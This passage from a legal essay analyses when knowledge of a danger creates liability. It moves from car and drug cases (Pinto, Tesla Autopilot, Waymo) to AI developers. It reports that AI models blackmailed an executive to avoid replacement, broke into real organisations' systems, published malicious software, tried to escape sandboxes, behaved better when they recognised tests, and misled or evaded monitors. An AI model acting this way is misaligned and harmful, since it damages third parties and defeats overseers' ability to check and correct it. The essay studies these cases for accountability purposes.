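A company whose software connects to its servers every day can easily meet the second condition, but one that sold lawnmowers for cash 20 years ago may not.

The supplier's letter to the accounting firm was such a warning, so it gave the firm notice and helped the supplier meet its own duty.

The same Restatement sets a much narrower duty to recall. A seller must recall a product only if a government order under a statute requires it, but a seller that starts a recall voluntarily must carry it out with reasonable care.

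Some products are so harmful that no warning is adequate. In *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), the Supreme Court of Pennsylvania held that a drug company breaches its duty of care if it starts or continues selling a drug with actual or constructive knowledge that the drug is "too harmful to be used ...". Catherine Lindsey had taken the weight-loss drug Redux for several months in 1997, the year its maker, Wyeth, withdrew it. She later died of a lung disease, and her mother sued. The court rejected Wyeth's argument that a negligence claim over a prescription drug could concern only a manufacturing flaw or a poor warning. It did not decide whether Redux was too harmful for anyone to use.

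This duty is narrow, since a drug that badly harms most patients but helps a few would not meet the test. Federal law limits it further. In *Mutual Pharmaceutical v. Bartlett* (2013), the maker of a generic drug could not lawfully change the drug's composition or label. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected the argument that the maker could have avoided state-law liability by ceasing to sell the drug.

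The rules therefore demand quite different things of people who have notice:

| Who has notice | What the rule requires | Where it stops short |
|---|---|---|
| Employer | Investigate, then supervise, reassign or dismiss | No liability if a reasonable response fails |
| Parent | Control the child, or warn people who will be exposed | No duty where the parent had no chance to intervene |
| Manufacturer of a risky product | Warn users after the sale | No duty to repair or recall without a government order |
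| Manufacturer of a drug nobody should take | Stop selling it | Does not apply if some patients benefit |

Warning people is usually the easiest of these measures, but it protects only those who can act on the warning. The babysitter could have refused to look after the boy, but a warning in a car's manual doesn't help a pedestrian the car is about to hit.

### Why internal test reports lead to punitive damages

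Section 908 of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts* allows punitive damages for outrageous conduct, meaning conduct that shows an "evil motive" or "reckless indifference to the rights of others". Companies seldom want to hurt their customers, so most product cases turn on reckless indifference. A negligence claim can succeed because a company should have known of a danger, but a jury deciding whether to punish will want evidence that someone did know and went ahead anyway. Internal test reports can show when the company knew, who read the results, and sometimes how much a repair would have cost.

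The best-known example is *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co.* (1981). A Ford Pinto stalled on a California freeway, another car hit it from behind, and it caught fire. The driver died and a 13-year-old passenger, Richard Grimshaw, was severely burned. Ford's crash tests had shown that the fuel tank could rupture at around 20 miles an hour, and there was evidence that about $15 of changes per car would have made it much safer. The jury awarded $125 million in punitive damages, which the trial judge cut to $3.5 million. Without the tests, Grimshaw's lawyers could still have argued that the tank was badly designed, but they would have struggled to prove that Ford's managers knew of the danger and chose to save the money.

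### What Tesla knew about distracted drivers

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S near Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. Autopilot is a driver-assistance system that steers within a lane and adjusts the car's speed, but the driver is supposed to watch the road. McGee was pressing the accelerator and driving at 62 miles an hour when he dropped his phone and bent to find it. The car went through a T-intersection and hit a parked SUV. Naibel Benavides Leon and Dillon Angulo were standing beside the SUV, and the crash killed Benavides Leon and seriously injured Angulo. McGee later admitted that he, not the car, was responsible for stopping at signs.

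In August 2025 a federal jury found Tesla 33 percent responsible for a fatal Autopilot crash. It awarded $19.5 million to Benavides's estate and $23.1 million to Angulo, plus $200 million in punitive damages, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026).

The *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), from the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, contains much of the evidence about Tesla's knowledge. After a fatal Autopilot crash in 2016, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but cannot order repairs, wrote to Tesla and five other carmakers, recommending that they stop drivers from using such systems in conditions the systems were not designed for and find better ways to detect inattention. Tesla did not reply. Its manual restricted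 the steering feature to highways and limited-access roads, yet the car let McGee use it on a two-lane rural road with cross traffic.

Tesla also had information about McGee himself. In the three months he had owned the car, it had recorded 23 "strikeouts" for inattentive driving. He often responded by pulling over, shifting into park and back into drive, and turning Autopilot on again. Tesla did not significantly restrict his use of Autopilot.

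#### Which earlier crashes counted as notice

The plaintiffs wanted the jury to hear about 232 other crashes, but Judge Beth Bloom admitted three. She explained in her *Order on Admissibility of Other Accidents* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, 2025) that earlier accidents can prove notice if they are substantially similar to the one at issue and not too remote in time, and if their value as evidence outweighs the risk of prejudice.

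Tesla pointed out that none of the three drivers was pressing the accelerator or reaching for a dropped object, and that all had their hands off the wheel. One was watching a film, another was asleep, and the third was distracted for an unknown reason. Bloom thought these differences were a matter of how much weight the jury should give the evidence. All three drivers had stopped paying attention while Autopilot was on, which tended to show that Tesla knew its monitoring did not keep drivers alert. This reasoning seems similar to Rav Zevid's when he extended a warning about gored oxen to other species.

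She excluded the other 229 because the plaintiffs had not supplied basic facts about them, such as the model of car, what it hit, and whether the crash happened before or after McGee's. Without those details, they were worth less as proof of notice than three well-documented incidents. She also excluded the NTSB board's accident reports, as federal law requires, although the plaintiffs could use its investigators' factual reports. A jury may therefore never see a government body's formal conclusions about a danger, which are the closest equivalent here to the Babylonian district's warning.

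#### Whether the knowledge justified punishment

Florida's standard is stricter than the Restatement's. A carmaker must have shown a reckless disregard for human life "equivalent to manslaughter", and the plaintiff must prove this by clear and convincing evidence. Bloom let the jury consider whether Tesla's conduct met that standard because there was evidence that Tesla had been warned and could have restricted Autopilot to suitable roads but had not.

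A Florida appeals court had reached the opposite result a few months earlier in *Tesla v. Banner*, which arose from one of the three crashes that Bloom later admitted as evidence. It found no evidence that Tesla knew, or should have known, that its system was likely to kill or badly injure someone, and it described Autopilot as state-of-the-art. Bloom replied that the *Banner* judges had ruled at an early stage and lacked the evidence she had about what Tesla knew, what it could have fixed and what other manufacturers had achieved.

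She upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit. The *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which other business groups joined, argues that no car on sale in 2019 would have prevented the crash. It says that restricting Autopilot by location and monitoring drivers by camera were not industry custom, and that braking for hazards outside the lane could have made cars stop for things that weren't there. It also argues that Florida does not allow punitive damages against a manufacturer whose product meets all industry standards. If the court accepts this last argument, Tesla's knowledge may hardly matter to punitive damages, because a company that knew of a danger could still avoid them by meeting those standards.

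The brief also objects that the $200 million punitive award is almost five times the $42.6 million in compensation Tesla owes. That is correct, but the award is only about one and a half times the victims' total compensation of about $129 million, which includes McGee's share. The choice of figure matters because Florida normally caps punitive damages at three times the compensatory award. The cap rises to four times if the company acted solely for unreasonable financial gain and one of its policymakers actually knew how dangerous the conduct was, and there is no cap if the company specifically intended the harm.

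The Chamber's case page, *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026), lists the appeal as pending. Electrek reports that a Florida bill to limit the liability of companies that make driving systems, and to allow punitive damages only in narrow circumstances, died in committee in March 2026.

### Waymo and the stopped school buses

Unlike Tesla, Waymo can't blame a human driver, because its taxis have none. In the autumn of 2025, school bus cameras in Austin, Texas, repeatedly recorded the taxis passing buses that had stopped to let children on or off. Waymo wrote to the school district on 5 November to reassure it about software updates. The district's lawyer replied that there had been 19 incidents, five of them since that letter, and asked Waymo to keep its cars off the roads while children travel to and from school (quoted in Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing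 Problems*).

This notice was about as good as a victim's lawyer could hope for, because the district described a specific behavior, had it on video, and proposed a remedy. The NTSB's letter to Tesla, by contrast, contained only general recommendations to six companies.

Waymo finished updating its software on 17 November, but another of its cars passed a bus on 1 December. Three days later the district showed Waymo the new violation and repeated its request. The company "disagreed with our risk assessment and refused to cease operations", a district spokesperson said in Community Impact's *Waymo recalls software after self driving cars pass Austin ISD school buses* (2025). According to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), Waymo maintained that the update had made its cars better than human drivers in these situations. On 10 December it filed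 a recall covering 3,067 vehicles. The remedy was the November update, so the recall put the problem on the public record without changing the software further.

The violations continued. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes one on 12 January 2026. The taxi correctly stopped for the bus and sent a query to a remote assistant in Michigan about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered no, and the taxi drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. Nobody was hurt. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, which gives some support to Waymo's comparison with human drivers.

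In November 2026 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which oversees recalls, opened an inquiry into whether Waymo's remedy was adequate. It found that most of the incidents it identified happened after Waymo said the update was complete, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026). The regulator has not decided whether the remedy was inadequate.

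If a taxi had hit a child on 12 January, Waymo could have argued that it had repaired the software fault it had notice of, and that a human mistake caused this accident. The English judges in the case of Tommy, the horse that reared because of heart failure, might have been receptive, since they required the keeper to know of the particular trigger. Judge Bloom's approach would have helped Waymo much less, because she accepted crashes with different immediate causes as notice of the same underlying danger. The district's request would also have counted against the company. Keeping the taxis away from school buses for a few hours a day would have protected children whatever caused the next violation, while a software repair could fix only the causes Waymo had already found.

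## When a test result counts as notice

Waymo heard about the school buses from a school district, but an AI developer often discovers a dangerous propensity in its own tests. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published an early example, *Agentic Misalignment*, in June 2025. Its researchers gave 16 models from several companies control of email accounts at fictional firms. In one scenario, the emails revealed that an executive planned to replace the model and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash tried to blackmail him in 96 percent of runs, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 did so in 80 percent. The researchers had deliberately left the models few other options, and Anthropic knew of no such blackmail in real use. At that point, a developer could still argue that nothing like this happened outside a made-up story.

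### Tests that reached real systems

That argument became harder to make in 2026. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four incidents in which Claude models under test broke into real organisations' systems. In each exercise, the model had to retrieve a secret from a fictional target. The model was told it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected.

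Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public repository. Fifteen outside machines installed it, and the model then entered a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name was almost the same as its fictional target's and deleted records there. An unreleased research model broke into an outside system but stopped when it identified its target as real. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to quit its exercise eight times, but a fault in the test software prevented it. It then broke into a stranger's machine.

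The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, had a similar incident in July 2026, during a test in which it had deliberately left internet access on. It ran one hacking challenge 122 times with several models, and in 10 runs an agent acted against real people or organisations, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. Nine of those 10 were among Mythos 5's 43 runs (Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident*, 2026), which leaves one among the other models' 79 runs. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real software project and used fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. AISI (2026) found that no real-world harm resulted.

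Anthropic then built simulations to measure how often its models would do such things. One was a hacking exercise that a model could solve only by going outside the permitted targets. Another was a set of tasks that a model could finish only by getting past the limits of a sandbox, an environment that restricts what an agent can reach. The table gives the share of runs in which each model misbehaved.

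| Claude model | Severely harmful act in the hacking exercise | Attempt to leave the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

### Does provoked misconduct show a propensity?

A developer can object that its own test provoked the behavior. Anthropic's simulations used an automated auditor that tried to draw out misconduct, so the company thinks the misconduct rates it measured are probably higher than a fixed test would produce. It also doesn't know how often customers' agents meet such conditions. Similarly, the rabbis spared the stadium ox because people had induced it to gore.

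The English rule on temporary characteristics, such as those of a bitch with pups, seems a closer fit. A provoked result gives notice of what an agent does in particular circumstances, and its importance depends on how often those circumstances occur in use. Few AI office assistants will find out that the person about to replace them is having an affair, but many will get a task that can't be done as specified, with unclear limits on what they may touch. The sandbox tasks were ordinary software and data work, and nobody had asked the models to attack anything, yet Mythos 5 tried to get past the boundary in more than half its runs.

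A developer can also object that the model acted on the assumption that no real people were involved. In every simulated hacking run where Mythos 5 did something severely harmful, its written reasoning treated some part of the situation as fake. In 76 percent of these runs it treated the whole environment as simulated, and in the rest it treated the machines as real but the people as bots or actors. A police dog that bites only padded sleeves in training is no danger to the public if it can tell a sleeve from an arm, and the developer's objection likewise depends on whether the model can tell a simulation from a real situation.

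Mythos 5 could apparently tell when a system was real but didn't act on it. Anthropic showed the outputs from the incident one at a time to fresh copies of the model, which judged 79 percent of them to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly read only about 1 percent that way. Anthropic also replayed the moment before the model committed to publishing the malicious software, adding signs that the internet was real. The model then acknowledged that the target might be real in 88 percent of replays, up from about 11 percent, but it went ahead about as often as before. It abandoned that route only when a line of text explicitly identified the machine as live on the public internet.

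*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports similar findings from AISI. Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where, if asked directly, it answered that doing so would harm real people. The researchers recommend treating misconduct in a simulation as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions that it is in one. That seems right for Mythos 5, but the objection to simulated evidence has more force for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, which did severe harm only after stating that the environment was fake. They were correct, and Anthropic concedes that its simulations may have contained clues that they were not real.

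### Does notice of one kind of misconduct cover another?

Anthropic had reported milder misconduct before the incidents. Its system cards described how an earlier model, Mythos Preview, had searched for users' login details, and how Claude Fable 5 had talked itself into price-fixing in a simulated business after calling the practice unethical. The company regards the break-ins as more severe cases of the same two failings, which it calls recklessness and biased reasoning. A victim's lawyer would emphasize this, since it implies that the developer already knew about the propensity. The defence would point out that Anthropic's testing before release had not revealed misconduct this serious. As with the horses, the answer depends on how specifically a court describes the danger, because Anthropic had notice that its models could be reckless but not that one would publish malicious software.

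Rav Zevid and Rav Pappa disagreed about whether an ox that gores oxen should count as a danger to donkeys. They couldn't run an experiment to find out, but a developer can test whether a model that misbehaves in one way also misbehaves in another. If general recklessness caused both kinds of misconduct in the table, the models that did worst in the hacking exercise should also have tried hardest to leave the sandbox. But the correlation between the eight models' rankings on the two tests is zero. Mythos 5.1 had the third-highest rate of severe harm in the hacking exercise, yet it never tried to leave the sandbox. A third simulation imitated the breach of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and none of the eight carried out the attack.

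The figures favour Rav Pappa's narrower view that an owner has notice only of the danger the animal has already shown. The exception is Mythos 5, which did badly on both tests and resembles the ox that gores an ox, a donkey and a camel. But eight models are too few to settle the question, and Anthropic has reservations about how precisely its tests rank them.

### Do one company's findings put every developer on notice?

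News of these incidents spread quickly in the industry. OpenAI disclosed on 21 July 2026 that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment. Nine days later, Anthropic described its own first three incidents in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) and encouraged other developers to check their records. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* recounts how a Meta model also hacked a real company during a safety test.

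American product law already holds manufacturers to what experts in their field know. In *Borel v. Fibreboard* (1973), Clarence Borel had installed asbestos insulation for over 30 years and developed a fatal lung disease. A federal appeals court held that the manufacturers had to keep up with scientific discoveries about their products and test them, so their own ignorance did not excuse them. By that standard, a developer that released an agent in late 2026 without considering whether it might break into outside systems would have trouble arguing that such a break-in was unforeseeable. Monroy warns companies in *How Rogue AI May Shape Corporate Liability, Responsibility* that jurors may treat an agent's unexpected conduct as foreseeable and as evidence of inadequate safeguards.

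In Anthropic's hacking exercise, rates of severe harm ranged from 12 percent to 82 percent among models from a single company. Järviniemi and colleagues found similar problems in other providers' models, though the problems were most prominent in Mythos 5. Another company's results therefore give a developer good reason to test its own model, but they don't reliably predict what it will find. A developer that reads those results and does nothing should have constructive notice only of what a reasonable test of its own model would have revealed.

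The subject of the published finding also matters. All four of Anthropic's incidents happened in exercises built by one outside supplier, and The Next Web concludes that the problem lies more in how evaluations are supplied than in the models. On that reading, other developers had notice that a supplier's test environments might be open to the internet, and the sensible response was to check them. Anthropic accepts that isolation would have prevented the incidents but thinks its models should have behaved properly anyway. A developer could therefore have notice of two dangers, exposed test environments and misbehaving models, and deal with only one.

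Users may face the same issue. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* proposes strict criminal liability for users over risks that are common knowledge. Few people outside the industry would have read these reports, so it could be some time before the risk of break-ins by agents is common knowledge.

### Retraining, copies and new owners

Every copy of the same version of an AI model has the same propensities. If an agent misuses a password at one accounting firm, its developer has learned something about every firm that runs that version with similar tools and instructions. An owner whose dog bites someone, by contrast, learns little about other dogs, even of the same breed.

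A new version is harder to classify because the developer has changed the model, sometimes to remove the propensity. The rabbis discounted an ox's peaceful days if nothing had provoked it, and a developer should similarly have to show that the new version behaves safely in the situation that provoked the old one. Anthropic put its newer models in the same situation, and Mythos 5.1 caused severe harm in 33 percent of runs, down from 82 percent for Mythos 5. That is a large improvement, but a dog that bit a third of the visitors who provoked it would still be dangerous, so notice should carry over. The rate of leaving the sandbox fell from 59 percent to zero, which gives the developer a much better case that notice of that propensity should not carry over.

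A developer also cannot assume that later models are safer. Severe harm occurred in 22 percent of runs with Opus 4.7, 39 percent with Opus 4.8, and 31 percent with Opus 5.

Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5 before its release. The training for the first included exercises that rewarded the model for accepting a legitimate obstacle and stopping. Anthropic left these exercises out of the second because it had weak evidence that they made the model lazy and little evidence that they helped. The second version scored slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the variation Anthropic had seen between training runs. Employees found the second version much more usable, and Anthropic released it. The company now calls the decision a mistake based on imperfect information. In a later experiment, adding more of these exercises reduced the average score for biased reasoning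 from 4.1 to 2.8 on a ten-point scale.

A victim's lawyer would compare this with the Pinto, since Anthropic chose a more attractive product over a safer one. But Ford's tests had shown that the fuel tank could rupture, while Anthropic had a small difference in scores that might have been chance. The lower score seems better described as a reason to run more tests. *Operational Agency* would treat an AI system's safety design as evidence of how much care its maker took. Under that approach, the missing exercises could count against Anthropic even without proof that it knew the consequences.

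Further training can also create a propensity. Anthropic trained a copy of Opus 4.8 to be more willing to cheat at tasks for a reward. The ordinary Opus 4.8 never attacked the simulated Hugging Face, but the altered copy did in 38 percent of runs. When a deployer fine-tunes a model (trains it further for its own purposes), the developer's clean test result no longer applies to the product. The deployer knows it has changed the model and should have to test it again.

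A deployer who changes nothing and never saw the developer's results has no actual notice, although a published system card may give it constructive notice. The developer still has notice, as the Roman master who knew still did after he sold the slave. The details of a warning to the deployer can matter a great deal. When Anthropic replayed the Mythos 5 incident with a reminder to touch only the systems named in the task, the model stopped 90 percent of the time if the reminder was the last thing it had read, but only 40 percent of the time if it had taken three more steps since. A deployer who had heard only that the agent sometimes exceeds its task might write a restriction at the top of the instructions and think that was enough.

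### Whose knowledge counts as the company's

A company can know things only through its people and records. Under the usual American rule, a company is treated as knowing whatever an employee knows that is material to that employee's duties. A safety researcher's discovery that a model breaks into systems would count as the company's knowledge, even if the researcher never told the managers who decided to release the model.

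Suppose the researcher knows the model misbehaves when a task is impossible, and a salesman knows that a customer will be giving it impossible tasks. Neither knows that the customer's neighbours are in danger. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a customer repeatedly withdrew more than $10,000 in cash by presenting several cheques at once, and the bank did not report the withdrawals as federal law required. An appeals court let the jury treat the bank as knowing everything its employees knew between them. In 2010, another appeals court refused to let a jury combine employees' knowledge this way to decide whether a government contractor had knowingly made false claims. Pooling knowledge suits rules based on what a company should have realised much better than it suits punishment, because a company can have pooled knowledge even when nobody made a conscious choice. For punitive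 damages in California, the knowledge or approval must come from an officer, director or managing agent.

Unread records are a larger problem for AI developers than for most companies. The Opus 4.6 incident happened in January 2026, but Anthropic did not find it until August. Its first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed the relevant set. It then searched 481 million transcripts, using software to select 9.2 million for a Claude model to review. It found no other cases as serious. The January transcript resembles the accounting firm's unread log, except that no staff could read 481 million transcripts. A court would have to decide when a careful developer would have run the automated search, and it may well choose an earlier date now that Anthropic has shown such a search can be done.

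Some of those records contain the model's own observations. During its attack, Opus 4.7 wrote that it had reached a real website with 433 real users. If an employee had known this, the law would probably have treated the company as knowing it too. Software is not an employee, so a court would more likely treat the model's statement as a line in an unread document, which gives constructive notice at most.

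Automated monitors can also overlook evidence in the logs they read. When Anthropic ran one of its monitors on the Mythos 5 transcript, the monitor flagged only about 1 percent of the model's actions, because the model's reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about half. A developer that relied on such a monitor could honestly say it had checked the log, but that excuse should carry less weight once the developer has learned how easily the monitor is misled.

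Even people who read the record may misunderstand it. In July, Anthropic described its first three incidents as closer to operational failures, largely because the models had written that they were in a simulation. By September it had concluded that the models were misaligned, though it had known the main facts in July. If notice means knowing what the animal or agent did, Anthropic had it in July, but if it means recognising a propensity, Anthropic arguably had it only in September. The narrower definition would favour dog owners, since many of them blame the person who was bitten rather than recognise a propensity in the dog.

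### Three failures, or none, in 10,000 runs

Suppose a developer runs an agent 10,000 times and it misuses a password in three of those runs. The best estimate of the failure rate is 300 per million runs. With so few failures, the estimate is rough, and the 95 percent confidence interval is about 60 to 880 per million.

Suppose another developer runs its own agent 10,000 times and sees no failures. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of that result is (1 − *p*) to the power of 10,000. That chance falls to 5 percent when *p* is about 0.0003, which is again 300 in a million. More generally, after *n* runs without a failure, the 95 percent upper limit on the rate is about 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. To lower the limit to one in a million, the developer would need about three million clean runs.

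So a developer with no failures can't rule out the rate that the other developer measured. If 20 developers each ran 10,000 tests on agents that fail 300 times in a million, about one of them would see no failures. Its tests would give it no notice, even though its agent was as dangerous as the others. A developer that ran no tests would also have no notice from testing.

A dog that bites strangers at the same rate, 300 per million encounters, will bite about once a year if it meets ten strangers a day. It has a one-in-three chance of getting through its first year without biting anybody. Its owner may honestly think it harmless, and after the first bite can muzzle the one animal involved. A developer whose agent handles a million tasks a day should expect 300 failures on the first day. It cannot know who will suffer from them, but it can be practically certain that some will occur. The *Restatement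 (Third) of Torts* does not treat a harm as intentional merely because a business can predict it statistically, since a railway can also predict that it will injure people. But a developer that can forecast 300 failures a day can hardly claim that it did not expect the first one.

All of this assumes that the test runs resemble real use. The seven runs behind Anthropic's four incidents are about one in 69 million of the transcripts it searched, while Mythos 5 did severe harm in 82 percent of the simulated hacking runs. Neither figure is an estimate of how often a customer's agent would do something similar, because the search mostly covered situations that gave the models no occasion to break in anywhere, while every simulated run gave them one.

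### Why a clean result may prove little

The rule of three fails if a model behaves better when it notices it is being tested. In the 2025 blackmail experiments, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55 percent of runs where it stated that the scenario was real, but in 6.5 percent of runs where it stated that it was in a test. Suppose a model recognises nine tests out of ten and always behaves well when it does. Then only 1,000 of 10,000 clean runs are informative, and the upper limit on its failure rate rises from 300 to 3,000 in a million.

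METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk that Opus 4.6 would sabotage its users' work. It disagreed mainly about how sensitive the alignment tests were, because the model's awareness of being evaluated might have weakened them. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports a similar disagreement between Anthropic and AISI about whether models newer than Mythos 5 behaved better because of improved training or because they noticed the tests.

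Investigators often detect this awareness by reading what a model writes while it works, but models increasingly solve hard problems without writing anything down. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), from the Chinese technology news service 凤凰网科技, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems without written working that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models was about six minutes. Newer models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, but struggled to do so over tens of thousands of words.

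AISI also told models to try to escape from simulated sandboxes while a monitor had access to their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45 percent of Claude Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with under 15 percent for earlier models. The model refused to try in 64 percent of runs, so it escaped undetected in about 16 percent of all runs. AISI tested a pre-release version with its safeguards turned off, and the monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions. The experiment measured the models' ability to escape, not their inclination to, since they were following instructions. But it shows that the absence of an alarm is weaker evidence of good behavior than it was a year earlier.

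Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, found that some of these properties had weakened faster than they anticipated. Winter (2026), in *Suspicious Minds*, argues that AI that nobody can monitor undermines accountability. If a developer knows that its model can recognise tests, or can reason without leaving a record, a clean test result should therefore defeat a claim of constructive notice only if the developer also shows that the test could have caught the misconduct.

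### What makes a finding strong notice

Repetition matters because a single failure is consistent with very different failure rates. The other models failed once in 79 runs at AISI, so their rate could be anywhere from about 0.03 to 7 percent. Mythos 5 failed nine times in 43 runs, which puts its rate between roughly 10 and 35 percent, and even 10 percent is high enough to require a response.

The AISI runs were also more realistic than any simulation, because the agents acted on the live internet against real people. The blackmail experiments had far higher rates, but they took place in an invented company with most of the alternatives closed off. I expect a court would give more weight to the nine failures in the AISI runs than to the 96 percent blackmail rate.

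Severity affects how much a developer must do about a finding. A model that rounds invoices wrongly in one run in five needs correcting, but a model that breaks into strangers' systems as often may need to stay off the market until its developer fixes it. A rare failure can also call for a strong response if the harm would be serious enough.

A test result that closely matches the later harm can make up for weakness in the other respects. Suppose the accounting firm's agent ran on Mythos Preview, which had searched for users' login details in testing. That finding was mild compared with blackmail, and Anthropic considered it less serious than the later break-ins. But the photographer lost an archive because an agent found a password and used it, so the photographer's lawyer would find this result more useful than anything else in the system card.

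## What current law does with an AI developer's knowledge

If the photographer sued the agent's developer in an American court, with that system card as evidence, the claim would probably be for negligence. According to Ramakrishnan, negligence is the only tort liability (civil liability for wrongful harm) that clearly applies to AI developers today. Product liability is strict in some respects, but no state court has clearly decided whether software is a product or a service. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that courts are unlikely to make AI developers strictly liable under current law, at least if they see AI as socially useful. Without strict liability, a victim would have to show that the developer was careless in testing, releasing, monitoring or restricting the model.

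### When releasing a model is negligent

The photographer would first have to show that the harm was foreseeable. A test in which the agent used stray passwords would largely establish this. Without such a test, the photographer's lawyer could point to break-ins by other companies' models. Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue* notes that this argument could become easier to make as such incidents become more frequent.

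Foreseeing a harm doesn't oblige a company to prevent it at any cost. American judges often explain reasonable care with a formula from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose in New York Harbor. A company should take a precaution if its burden *B* is less than the probability of the harm *P* multiplied by the size of the loss *L*:

*B* < *P* × *L*

Suppose the developer could stop its agent from using any password the user hadn't supplied, but the restriction would cost $50,000 in lost business per million tasks. One misused password in 100 leads to a loss of $40,000. If the developer reasonably believes that its agent misuses ten passwords in a million tasks, it expects losses of $4,000, and leaving out the restriction looks reasonable. If tests show that the same agent misuses 300, the developer should expect losses of $120,000, and releasing the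 agent without the restriction looks negligent.

Skipping the test may not help the developer. If a careful company would have run a $5,000 test that revealed the 300 misuses, the developer had constructive notice of them. But the photographer has to prove what a careful company would have tested, which is difficult while the industry is still working out its norms. The photographer would not have to prove this if the developer had actual test results showing the misuses.

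Knowledge doesn't always make a release negligent either. If the restriction cost $200,000 per million tasks, the developer could know about the 300 misuses, release the agent without the restriction and still have taken reasonable care. Under a rule like scienter, it would still have to pay for the harm. In practice, a developer might not want to show a jury that calculation, given how the Pinto jury reacted to Ford's savings.

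#### Harms for which knowledge may not matter

Even a developer that knows its agent is dangerous may not be liable in negligence for purely financial loss, because companies have a duty to avoid causing such loss only in narrow circumstances. Ramakrishnan imagines a careless developer whose AI sales agent malfunctions and defrauds a customer. Under existing doctrine, the developer probably owes the customer nothing. He proposes that courts extend the duty to agents that do things that would be crimes or intentional wrongs if a person did them. The photographer might face the same difficulty. A developer could argue that the $40,000 was only a financial loss, since American courts have disagreed in insurance disputes about whether lost data counts as physical damage.

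In other cases, the model's conduct may be so bad that the victim shouldn't need evidence of what the developer knew. Ramakrishnan's example is a chatbot that encourages a child to commit suicide. He expects lawyers for the child's family could usually find evidence of carelessness, but the search costs money and makes the outcome less certain, so the family may settle for less or never sue. He proposes letting such a case reach the jury on the model's behavior alone. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, made a similar point to Axios about a self-driving car that runs a red light. The same might well apply to an agent that logs into a stranger's account with a password it found.

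Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, thinks existing tort law can deal with AI agents if courts refine it in a few places. He rejects the common view that unpredictable AI makes causation impossible to prove, and compares the problem to medical malpractice, where nobody may know whether better treatment would have saved the patient. He would also treat inadequate training data as a manufacturing defect. American manufacturers are strictly liable for those, so the developer's knowledge would no longer matter. Ramakrishnan doubts that these models' serious flaws fit that category. A typical manufacturing defect affects one bottle and not the others, whereas every copy of a model has the same training.

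### California's AB 316

A developer might still reply that the agent acted on its own. California closed off that reply with AB 316, now section 1714.46 of the Civil Code, which took effect on 1 January 2026. A defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system may not argue that the system autonomously caused the harm. The developer could still argue that:

- its own conduct did not cause the loss, for example because the archive was already corrupt;
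- it could not have foreseen the loss;
- somebody else shares the blame, such as an accounting firm that ignored its supplier's letter;
- it took reasonable care, since AB 316 does not relieve the photographer of proving negligence.

AB 316 bars a developer from arguing that the agent caused the harm by itself, but the developer can still argue that it had no reason to expect the agent to do so. The same evidence might support either argument, so the foreseeability argument could restore much of the banned defence. It fails if a test result revealed the agent's propensity to act that way. AB 316 therefore doesn't make a developer with notice owe more, but the developer's knowledge remains one of the main issues in dispute.

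### Laws that require developers to report incidents

Three recent laws require developers to tell a public body about certain incidents. A report fixes a date by which the company knew.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU AI Act, Article 55 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Developers of frontier models, meaning the most advanced ones | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" |
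| To whom | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | European AI Office |
| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours | "Without undue delay" |
| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 2 August 2025, with fines from August 2026 |
| Can a victim sue for a breach? | No | No | Not under the Act itself |

#### California and New York

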